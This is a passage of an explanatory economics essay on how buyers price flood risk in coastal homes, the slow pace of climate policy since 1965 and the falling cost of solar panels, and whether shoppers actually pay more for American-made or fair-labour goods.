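A house lasts much longer than a car, so its price should reflect risks further in the future. But the homes most exposed to the sea often have the best access to it, and people pay more for that. We could therefore learn little about how buyers weigh the risk by comparing the prices of coastal and inland homes.

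In *Disaster on the Horizon*, Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017) compared homes that had similar recorded features and were equally far from the beach, but differed in whether a rising sea would reach them. Exposed homes sold for about 7% less. The discount was larger for homes that the sea would reach sooner. In an early draft, they reported a discount of 22% for homes that one foot of sea-level rise would reach, 9% for those first reached at four or five feet, and 6% for those first reached at six.

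The researchers found no difference in rents between exposed and unexposed homes. If exposed homes were damper or had worse views, tenants would pay less for them too, but a tenant who will leave in two years has no reason to care about the sea level in 2080. The equal rents therefore suggest that buyers were paying less because of future risk and not because the homes were worse to live in.

Even homes that the sea should not reach for almost a century sold for 4% less. Ordinary discounting can produce a gap of this size. If a house is certain to be worthless in 100 years and would otherwise have kept its value, the loss is worth 5.2% of its price today at a discount rate of 3% and 0.8% at 5%. A 4% gap implies a rate of about 3.3%. Since the loss is not certain, some buyers must be using an even lower rate or worrying that trouble will come sooner. Buyers may also expect future buyers to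 be scared off long before the water arrives.

Murfin and Spiegel (2020) found little sign of a discount. They used the fact that land is sinking along some coasts and rising along others, so two homes at the same height above the tide can face flooding at different dates. This matters because buyers may also like higher ground for its view or better drainage, and researchers could mistake that preference for fear of flooding. Comparing prices with rents partly addresses this problem, but buyers and renters may care about different features. The size of the average discount therefore remains in dispute.

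### Who believes in the risk

An average discount can also combine buyers who disagree about the risk. Bernstein and colleagues found that sophisticated buyers and communities worried about global warming drove the discount. It was 10% for homes whose owners lived elsewhere, which are often investments. Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020) found that homes at risk from rising seas sold for less in neighbourhoods where people believed in climate change than where they doubted it.

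Local belief in climate change might be correlated with other things that affect house prices, such as income or taste. Bonds offer a cleaner comparison, because their value to an investor doesn't depend on whether the investor likes living by the sea. In *Sea Level Rise and Municipal Bond Yields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) studied bonds that school districts in coastal counties repay from local revenue. Investors began to charge exposed districts more interest after scientists raised their projections of sea-level rise in 2013, and the effect was stronger in states where more people believed in climate change. But the effect was small, which suggests that investors didn't expect sea-level rise to make many districts default soon.

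Disagreement about the risk affects who buys coastal homes as well as what they pay. Suppose a house would sell for $500,000 if it were safe. One bidder thinks there is an even chance of losing $100,000, in today's money, and offers $450,000. Another puts the chance at 5%, offers $495,000 and gets the house. If there are enough buyers like her, exposed homes will sell for almost the full price even if most people are worried. Bakkensen and Barrage (2022) studied how buyers sort this way in coastal housing. Because of this sorting, high prices by the sea are weak evidence that the public is unconcerned, and the owners may be the people least prepared for a flood.

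### Showing buyers the flood risk

Some of these buyers may underestimate the risk because nobody has told them about it. In late 2020 the property website Redfin tested this on 17.5 million users, who did not know they were in an experiment. A random group saw an extra panel on each listing, with a flood score from 1 to 10 and the chance of a flood over 30 years. The scores came from First Street, a non-profit that models flood risk for individual properties. The panel was about two-thirds of the way down the page, and users couldn't filter searches by flood score. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

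Among people who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who saw the scores were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk after two months than those who didn't. The homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower. Seeing the scores didn't make them less likely to make an offer. To get a safer home, they accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for walking and cycling, but not fewer bedrooms or a smaller house. People who had been looking at safer homes barely changed their searches.

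The response was similar in Republican and Democratic counties, although American voters are deeply divided over climate change. Buyers can want to avoid a flooded home without accepting the science of global warming. The response was strongest for homes that First Street rated as high-risk but the official maps did not, which Fairweather and colleagues take as evidence that the information was new to buyers. In Mannheim, by contrast, many people bought no emission permits even after a presentation on climate change. Information seems to affect people's choices more when it concerns a loss they expect to bear themselves and a safer option is available at a similar price.

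The experiment also affected prices. By chance, some homes drew more viewers who could see the scores than others did. Showing a high-risk home's score to all of the experiment's viewers, rather than none, lowered its sale price by 1.7%, or about $7,000. Those viewers made up only about 8% of the market, so the researchers scaled up this effect and estimated that showing the score to everybody would lower prices by about 21%, or $85,000.

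The larger number is much less certain than the smaller one. The true effect could be greater than 21%, because the experiment still had uninformed bidders to hold prices up. It could also be far smaller, because a few informed but unworried bidders might be enough to hold prices up. The researchers note that $85,000 is not far from $66,000, the average flood damage under the national insurance programme. But a buyer faces only some chance of that damage, perhaps many years away, so she should deduct less than the full cost of one flood unless she expects repeated or unusually severe floods.

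There are two further reasons for some caution. The first is that two of the four researchers were working for Redfin when the paper came out, one as an employee and the other as a contractor. The second is that Metcalfe (2024) recorded the experiment in a public register of trials, under the title *Expecting Climate Change*, more than three years after it ended. Registering a trial in advance commits researchers to particular outcomes, so they can't pick the most striking ones later. Still, the experiment assigned users at random and had so many of them that the change in what they searched for is hard to dismiss.

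### Zillow takes the scores down

After the experiment, Redfin showed the scores to all its users, and other websites followed. Zillow, the largest US property website, added First Street's scores for flood, fire, wind, heat and air quality in 2024. Late in 2025 it removed them from more than a million listings. Garza (2025), in *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings*, reported that the site now sends users to First Street's own pages. Zillow said the change would let shoppers see the information in context and not just as a simple score.

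Zillow removed the scores after the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies property listings to websites, complained about flood assessments it considered inaccurate, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025). Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and some owners found they could not challenge a rating, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*.

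Agents have an interest in hiding bad news about a house, but the complaint about accuracy has some merit. FlowingData's *Zillow removed climate risk scores because property level modeling is not foolproof* (2025) quotes a scientist at the property data company Cotality, who explained that the damage depends on details such as the foundation, the basement and the height of the first floor. A national model has to rely on guesses for many of these. Fairweather and colleagues acknowledge that First Street's model will overstate the risk in some places and understate it in others, and that the public scores come without a margin of error. If a score can take $7,000 off the price of a house, one that overstates the risk harms the seller.

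A missing score can also harm buyers, who may overpay for a house that floods. An appeals process and a visible margin of error would have addressed much of the complaint about accuracy while still showing buyers the warning. A link helps only people who think to look for the information, and the Redfin results suggest that many buyers who would use it don't know they need it.

The dispute reached Congress in April 2026, when the Office of Rep. Casten (2026) published a letter to CMLS, a trade body for listing services. The letter cited Zillow's decision and noted that the US averaged nine weather disasters a year that each cost over $1 billion between 1980 and 2024, but 23 a year over the latest five years.

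### When somebody else pays for the flood

A well-informed buyer may still pay nearly full price for a risky house if she expects other people to cover part of the damage. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, which has a present value of $25,000 at a 4% discount rate if the risk never changes. A buyer who will bear the whole loss should offer $25,000 less than for a safe house. Her offer should be the same if she buys insurance for $1,000 a year, because the premium replaces the expected loss. If the premium is only $400, with taxpayers or other customers covering the rest, she should offer only $10,000 less. If she has no insurance but expects the government to pay for half of any damage, she should offer $12,500 less.

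In the last two cases, the buyer has judged her own costs correctly. The insurer or the government has shifted part of them onto other people, so she again has an incentive to free ride. Researchers who see only the sale price can't easily tell her apart from a buyer who has never thought about floods, so a small discount for risky homes doesn't by itself prove a lack of foresight.

Insurance can also make a risk easier to see, because an accurate premium turns a flood that may be decades away into a yearly bill that a buyer can compare with the mortgage. But most households in high-risk flood zones do not have even a basic policy, according to research that Fairweather and colleagues cite. Some may be counting on public aid, while others do not understand the risk. Owners also spend too little on protection, such as raising a house above flood level, because most of the benefit comes too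 far in the future.

The official flood maps, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency draws for the national flood insurance programme, add to the problem. Fairweather and colleagues write that local politicians and businesses have to agree to each map, which lets people who would lose from a higher rating resist it. New York City challenged a new map that put many more homes in the flood zone, according to slides from Columbia Business School. First Street's model, which includes flooding from heavy rain and expected climate change, puts about 1.7 times as many properties at a yearly flood risk of 1% as the official maps do. A buyer who relies on the official map may therefore think a house is safe when its risk is high.

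## Climate policy since 1965: how long governments took to act

A careful buyer can avoid a house that will flood, but only governments can make everyone cut emissions. In November 1965, US President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers gave him a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, with an appendix on carbon dioxide. They expected the air to hold about 25% more of the gas by 2000, enough to cause measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate. The actual increase was closer to 15%. The advisers suggested looking for ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles on the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel.

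### From warnings to treaties

In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the science on carbon dioxide and climate. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C. In the foreword to the panel's report, Verner Suomi warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warming trend was not a natural fluctuation. Later that year governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the evidence.

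Almost every country joined the UN climate convention of 1992, which committed them to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Rich countries also agreed to a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, but it set none for China or India, and the US never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries jointly promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

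Congress passed the first large American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022. It relied on tax credits for clean energy and set no limit on emissions. Estimates of its cost ran from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. In July 2025 a new Congress repealed part of the law, ending the credits for electric cars and home solar panels and giving wind and solar farms earlier deadlines to qualify for theirs. It kept the credits for grid batteries and nuclear power.

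### The decisions of 2026

The US went further on 7 January 2026, when President Trump announced that it would leave 66 international organisations. The list includes the IPCC and the 1992 convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. SEEC, a group in Congress, pointed out in *The US Will Stand Alone Outside the World's Climate Treaty* (2026) that every other country is in the convention.

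On 12 February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, and EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) abolished all those limits. The agency has since moved against other greenhouse gas rules. Courts may still rule against the agency, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

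In November 2026, the annual UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall agreement. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the EU for threatening to walk out, and wrote that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The talks run on consensus, so a small group of countries was able to block any wording on fossil fuels, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a target for electricity to meet 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035.

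The table shows these dates beside the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement. The emissions figures are estimates from the Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists, and those for years before 2025 are rounded.

| Year | Event | Emissions, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 11 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 22 |
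| 1992 | UN climate convention | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | 37 |
| 2025 | Partial repeal of the act | 38.4 |
| 2026 | US withdrawals; no pact in Antalya | 38.2 (projected) |

Yearly emissions are about 70% higher than when governments signed the convention. The small drop in 2026 may not last. Oil emissions fell by 1.9%, probably because the Iran conflict disrupted supplies, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) reports that the change in total fossil emissions could be anywhere from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. With deforestation and other land-use changes included, the year's carbon dioxide emissions come to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

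### Free riding between countries

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so countries face the same temptation as the million buyers of two products. Suppose a tonne does $185 of damage, the estimate that Rodemeier cites, and a country with 5% of the world's emissions suffers 5% of that damage. If it cuts a tonne alone, it prevents $9.25 of damage to itself and $175.75 to other countries. If it considers only its own interests, it will refuse any cut that costs more than $9.25 a tonne. If a treaty made every country cut by the same proportion, the country would gain from cuts costing up to $185 a tonne.

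American politicians have often opposed limits on emissions unless other countries accept them too. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. Canada joined the protocol but withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and faced no penalty.

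But in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reviewed the evidence and found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. If free riding were the main obstacle, governments would act only when others did. The EU kept cutting emissions after the US rejected Kyoto, and the UK set a binding long-term target in 2008. Aklin and Mildenberger put more weight on conflicts inside each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal miners and oil companies, and those who would gain.

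Free riding therefore explains weak treaties better than it explains which governments acted. The quarrel in Antalya was also partly about who should pay. Developing countries wanted more money and objected to the EU's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. That charge is a partial remedy for free riding, because the EU designed it to stop foreign producers from undercutting European ones that pay for their emissions.

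### Costs now and benefits later

Even a world government would have struggled to win support for climate policy, because voters pay for it years before they see most of the benefit. Whether the policy seems worthwhile can depend on the discount rate. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of about 1.4% and called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who preferred a rate close to the return on investments, about 5.5%, recommended starting slowly. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $249 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's.

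Voters seem to care more about present costs than either economist recommended. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters in Washington, a state that leans Democratic, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. In France, the government dropped a planned fuel tax increase after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. These measures would have applied to everyone in the state or country, so people who won't buy an offset may not vote for a tax either. Washington voters may still have worried, though, that the other 49 states would free ride.

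However, burning less fuel also makes the air cleaner, which brings some benefits quickly and close to home. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the air pollution cost of repealing US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits. A government that gives up these benefits can't be doing so only because the gains are distant or go to foreigners. Aklin and Mildenberger's explanation fits better here, since the few companies that pay for cleaner air know exactly what it costs them, while the many people who breathe it are poorly organised.

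### How much scientists still had to learn

In 1965 or 1979 a cautious politician could reasonably have asked for more research. Even the IPCC's first report, in 1990, did not claim to have clearly detected human influence on the climate. Its second, in 1995, found a "discernible" influence, and its fourth, in 2007, gave a chance of more than 90% that people had caused most of the recent warming. Emissions grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s even as the uncertainty shrank, which suggests that uncertainty was not the main reason for delay.

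Governments also acted before scientists had narrowed the most important estimate, which is how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was still the IPCC's range in 2013, and the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. By then most countries had signed three climate treaties.

Uncertainty about the size of a harm can strengthen the case for preventing it. If damage rises with the square of the warming, a certain 3°C of warming does 9 units of damage. An even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C also averages 3°C, but the damage would be either 2.25 or 20.25 units, an average of 11.25. A country that dislikes risk should therefore pay at least a quarter more to avoid the uncertain warming than to avoid the certain warming.

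The EPA based its 2026 repeal on legal arguments and did not challenge the science, according to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026). Doubts about the science can slow a policy, but removing them doesn't guarantee that a government will act.

### Organised doubt

Some of the doubt came from companies that had good evidence against it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the temperature projections that the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with actual temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C a decade, give or take 0.04°C, in line with academic and government projections.

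The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The company's projections scored 72% on average. The ones Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

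The company's public statements were different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act was unlikely to make much difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. In 1998 an Exxon employee helped to draft a plan at the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body. One of the plan's criteria for victory was that average citizens would recognise uncertainties in climate science. In 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and points out that its scientists published much of their work in journals. This helps to rebut the charge that it kept the science secret, but does little to answer the charge that its advertising contradicted its own research.

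It is harder to say how much delay this campaign caused, but one experiment shows that the tactic can work. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, and their estimates of the agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. The gain almost disappeared among people who also saw a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed. Opinion also divided along party lines during the years of the campaign. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Politicians and the media also contributed to that split, so the oil companies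 can't be blamed for all of it.

Organised campaigns to cast doubt on climate science probably did the most harm in the US, where they helped to keep the country, then the world's largest emitter, out of the Kyoto Protocol. They explain much less of the delay elsewhere. More than half of the growth in emissions since 1997 took place in China, whose government was trying to make a poor country richer and had little reason to be influenced by American advertising.

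### What lowered emissions

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. These figures come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s summary of its latest findings, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). They include methane and other gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

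Some of the cuts had little to do with the climate. American power companies replaced coal with gas largely because fracking had made gas cheap. Others came directly from policy. In 2012 the UK got about 40% of its electricity from coal. The government then subsidised wind farms and charged power stations for their carbon on top of the price of EU permits. The last coal plant closed in September 2024.

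Most climate policies have had less visible results. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 sudden drops in emissions that other causes could not explain. Subsidies and bans seldom produced a large drop by themselves and worked better when combined with a tax or another price on carbon. The method can't detect policies that work gradually, though, and the most important policies may have worked that way.

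### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, according to Second Thoughts, so a panel that sells for $100 today would have cost $40,000. Solar power made no financial sense for people who already had grid electricity. The first buyers were mostly space agencies and others who needed electricity where no power line could reach.

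A few governments subsidised solar power while it was still expensive. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on houses in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Chinese manufacturers, with help from state banks and local governments, built large factories to supply the German market and later the Chinese one. They now make more than four-fifths of the world's panels.

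Solar panel prices fell because manufacturers learned from experience and spread their costs over more panels. As a rule of thumb, the price has dropped by about a fifth with each doubling of the total number of panels ever made. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would therefore cut the price to about 11% of its starting level. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60% of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

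Until 2022, Germans paid a surcharge on their electricity bills to cover the guaranteed prices for solar, wind and other renewable power. At its peak in 2017 it was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. In the online supermarket, by contrast, most German shoppers declined to spend 24 cents on an offset. The surcharge applied to nearly everybody, so households could assume their neighbours were paying too.

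At first, the subsidies cut few emissions for the money spent. Their main benefit was to lower prices for later buyers, most of whom lived in other countries. Free-riding would lead governments to leave such spending to others, but Germany and China also hoped to build export industries. China succeeded, and most German panel makers went out of business.

Batteries followed a similar path, but their first buyers wanted them for camcorders and laptops. Subsidies and sales rules for electric cars, above all in China, then created a much larger market. According to surveys by the research company BloombergNEF, the price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost more than $66,000 in 2010 and about $6,500 in 2025.

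People no longer need to care about the climate to buy clean technology. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mainly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. Texas, whose leaders have mostly opposed climate policy, generates more wind power than any other state. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to Global Carbon Budget, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. But fossil fuels can still supply the other third of that growth, so emissions will fall steadily only when clean sources grow faster than demand.

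### Decades late, or better than feared

The first climate treaty came 27 years after the report to Johnson, the first binding targets 32 years after it, and the first large US climate law 57 years after it. Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors, said, "We've spent decades postponing cuts" (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know*). UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it. Even on its most ambitious remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That path requires emissions to fall 45% by 2035, while countries' pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

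A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. If yearly emissions are E, the total that can still be released is B, and emissions fall by the same fraction every year from now on, the fraction has to be:

yearly cut = E / (E + B)

The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still limit warming to 1.5°C. Emissions are now 43.3 billion tonnes a year, so staying within that budget would mean cutting them by 22% every year, which no large economy has ever managed for long. The world has released roughly 1,250 billion tonnes since 1992, so the budget then was about 1,400 billion. Annual emissions were about 28 billion tonnes, and cuts of 2% a year would have been enough. Even those cuts would have been expensive when solar panels and batteries cost many times what they do now, and poor countries would have had to grow with much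 less coal. But governments could at least have started paying for the technology sooner.

Projections of warming are more hopeful than they were in 2014, when the IPCC expected 3.7 to 4.8°C by 2100 if governments made no further effort. UNEP now projects 2.8°C under current policies, 0.9°C below the low end of that range, and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8% a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have spread faster than in even the most optimistic forecasts.

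A drop of 0.9°C is large. UNEP estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so 0.9°C equals the warming from about 45 years of emissions. By the same ratio, the carbon dioxide emitted since the 1992 convention has added about 0.6°C.

But governments can't take credit for all of the improvement. The highest of the old scenarios assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, which many energy researchers now think was never likely. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between 2024 and 2025, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that to changes in method. The current-policy projection did not fall in 2026, and the projection based on pledges rose to 2.6°C, from 2.3–2.5°C the year before. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*,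 points out that carbon dioxide emissions are running above all the main scenarios in the newest set for climate models, including the one labelled "High".

The case that governments acted late is stronger than the hopeful case, because it is based on emissions that have already happened rather than on a forecast for 2100. Still, cheap solar panels and batteries already exist. A government can repeal a tax credit or leave a treaty, as the US has done, but other countries will still know how to make cheap panels.

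## Buying domestic or imported goods: labels, prices and boycotts

The Chinese factories that made solar panels cheap also put most German panel makers out of business. Shoppers who dislike this kind of change can buy domestic goods instead, and most Americans tell pollsters they would pay extra to do so. If they did, companies would gain less from offshoring (moving production to another country, usually to cut costs). Whatever the overall effects of offshoring, we can ask whether the people who object to it buy domestic goods.

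### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2007, after news reports of contaminated Chinese products, Gallup asked 1,006 American adults about eight types of goods. For each, it asked whether they would be more likely to "pay up to twice as much" for a product made in the US or buy a cheaper one made in China. According to Gallup's *Putting a Premium on American-Made Products* (2007), 94% chose the American version for food, 82% for children's toys, 61% for household goods such as linens and kitchen items, and 50% for electronics.

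"Up to twice as much" includes people who would pay only 5% more, so these figures don't show that most people would pay double. The timing also matters, because a parent who pays more for a toy without lead paint is protecting her own child, which is a different motive from wanting to save a factory. US imports from China still grew the next year, from about $321 billion to about $338 billion.

Morning Consult (2017) asked 2,201 adults to choose between a $50 coat made overseas and a coat made in the US. When the American coat also cost $50, 84% chose it. The share fell to 70% at $60 and 52% at $75, so just over half said they would pay 50% more.

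In both polls, people with lower incomes were often more likely to say they would pay extra, even though they had less money to spend. For example, 62% of Gallup's respondents with household incomes below $35,000 said they would pay more for American electronics, compared with 40% of those with incomes of at least $75,000. Perhaps poorer people felt more threatened by foreign competition, but many respondents were probably expressing a view about imports rather than a plan to spend more.

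Many shoppers don't know where a product comes from when they buy it. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, only 39% of Americans said they had consistently been aware of which country products were made in before buying them in the past year (*“Made in the USA”?*). Groceries were the only one of six product types for which a majority thought being made in America was important. The share who choose by origin may be lower than 39%, since a shopper can read the label and buy the cheaper product anyway.

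### Screen protectors on eBay

For *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, Kong and Rao (2021) ran more than 900 eBay auctions to find out what the label is worth to people spending their own money. They sold American-made screen protectors for phones and watches, and varied only whether the listing said "Made in USA". The average selling price was 26 cents. Those with the claim sold for 7 cents more, a premium of 28%, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*.

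The winner of an eBay auction pays roughly what the second-highest bidder offered, so selling prices reflect only the keenest buyers. Kong and Rao therefore used a statistical model to include people who bid and lost or viewed the listing without bidding. The claim slightly increased the chance that a person would not want the product at all, but it raised the average value everyone else placed on the product by 44%, or about 11 cents. In a follow-up survey, conservatives were more likely to bid on the labelled product, and said they did so to support American companies and workers.

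Some people do pay for the label, but they had to give up only a few cents in this experiment. Rao doubted that buyers would pay 28% more for an American laptop. The researchers estimated that even the premium in the auctions was too small to justify moving a factory back to the US. It was large enough to tempt companies to use the label falsely, since doing so costs almost nothing.

Kong and Rao also studied four brands that dropped their "Made in USA" claim after an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which requires "all or virtually all" of a product with that label to be American. Weekly sales fell by 2% for Gorilla Glue, 6% for Loctite glue and nearly 20% for Tramontina cookware. Sales of Gorilla Tape followed a declining trend. Most customers kept buying, though some may not have noticed the change.

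### A showerhead at two prices

Ramon van Meer tested a much larger premium in the spring of 2025. His Texas company, Afina, sells filtered showerheads made in China and Vietnam, and new tariffs had made him wonder whether he could afford to make them in the US. He found that making them there would cost nearly three times as much. For about two weeks, visitors to a page on his website could choose between the usual showerhead for $129 and an American-made one for $239, with a short explanation of the price difference.

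Nobody bought the American version of the showerhead. News reports differ on the other numbers. In an interview for FOX 10 Phoenix's *Business owner facing steep tariffs tests whether people will pay*, van Meer said the Asian version had 584 sales from nearly 26,000 visits. NPR's *What a Texas showerhead salesman discovered about 'Made in the USA' labels* (2025) rounded the sales to about 600, while Allen mistook 25,650 visitors for customers in an online post. GOBankingRates' *Would You Pay More for Made-in-the-USA Products?*, which quotes van Meer's blog post about the test, reports that about 3,500 people added the Asian version to their carts and 24 added the American one.

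If these buyers had behaved as Gallup's respondents said they would for household goods, about 356 of the 584 would have chosen the American showerhead. None did, and chance can't explain a gap that large. If one buyer in 200 had been willing to pay $239, the probability of seeing no American sales would have been 0.995^584, or about 5%. The true share was therefore probably below one in 200, at least among people who shopped on this website.

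The website sometimes listed the American version first and preselected it, but this made no difference. Airline customers offsetting a flight were also less likely to keep a default that cost them much more. Here, an extra $110 on a $129 purchase was enough to make every buyer switch.

The test can't show what would have happened with a smaller price difference. Someone who would have paid $150 for an American showerhead bought the Asian one, just like someone who didn't care where it was made. A premium of 28%, as in the eBay auctions, would have made the price $165, and one of 44% would have made it $186. The two experiments are therefore consistent with each other, and they both contradict the polls only if we assume respondents meant they would pay nearly double.

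There are other reasons not to generalize from one product. People who care where a product is made may never have visited a website that sold imported showerheads. Van Meer was paying the tariffs that his result called into question, and his post about it had 10 million views. But he told GOBankingRates that he had expected a fifth of buyers to choose the American version, so he doesn't seem to have designed the test to get no sales of it. Some people do pay this much more. David Malcolm, who builds showerheads in California from domestic and imported parts, told NPR that his cost "maybe twice the price" of Chinese ones.

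Shoppers often have no American option. At a hardware store near Washington, NPR's reporter found that every showerhead came from China except a water-saving model made by Rick Whedon's family business in Connecticut. Whedon said the state had about 300 machine shops turning brass parts when the business started, and might have 75 now. Malcolm used to buy parts from a local shop, but it closed after most of its customers went overseas, and he now uses a supplier in Taiwan. Each closure makes it harder for the remaining companies to produce domestically, so what one generation of shoppers buys limits what the next can buy.

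### Socks, towels and coffee

Some people object to imports because of how foreign factories treat their workers. Prasad, Kimeldorf and colleagues (2004), in *Consumers of the World Unite*, tested whether this concern affects what people buy. In a Michigan department store, they put out two groups of identical athletic socks and labelled one group as made under good working conditions. When both groups cost the same, only 43% of customers chose the labelled socks, according to Hiscox and Smyth's summary in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?* When the labelled socks cost more, about 25% still chose them.

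The 43% is odd, because a shopper who cared even slightly about working conditions had no reason to take the other pair. Interviews explain much of this, since more than half of the customers had either not noticed the label or not understood it (Rode, Hogarth and Le Menestrel, 2006). *Ethical differentiation and market behavior*, which reports the interviews, also found that nearly a quarter of sales were of the labelled socks even when these cost 40% more. If the people who didn't notice or understand the label took the cheaper pair, those who paid extra were more than half of the customers who understood it. That share may be too high, since some customers may also have missed the price difference.

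Rode and colleagues avoided the problem of unnoticed labels by running a laboratory experiment. Students in Barcelona bought units of an imaginary product from three sellers and kept any money they didn't spend. One seller had higher costs, and for each unit it sold, the researchers donated the difference to a real charity fighting child labour. When this seller charged the highest price, it still made 17% of sales if buyers knew the size of the extra cost and 27% if they didn't. In a version with the same costs but no charity, it made 2%. Even with full information, most buyers chose the cheapest product, but a substantial minority did not.

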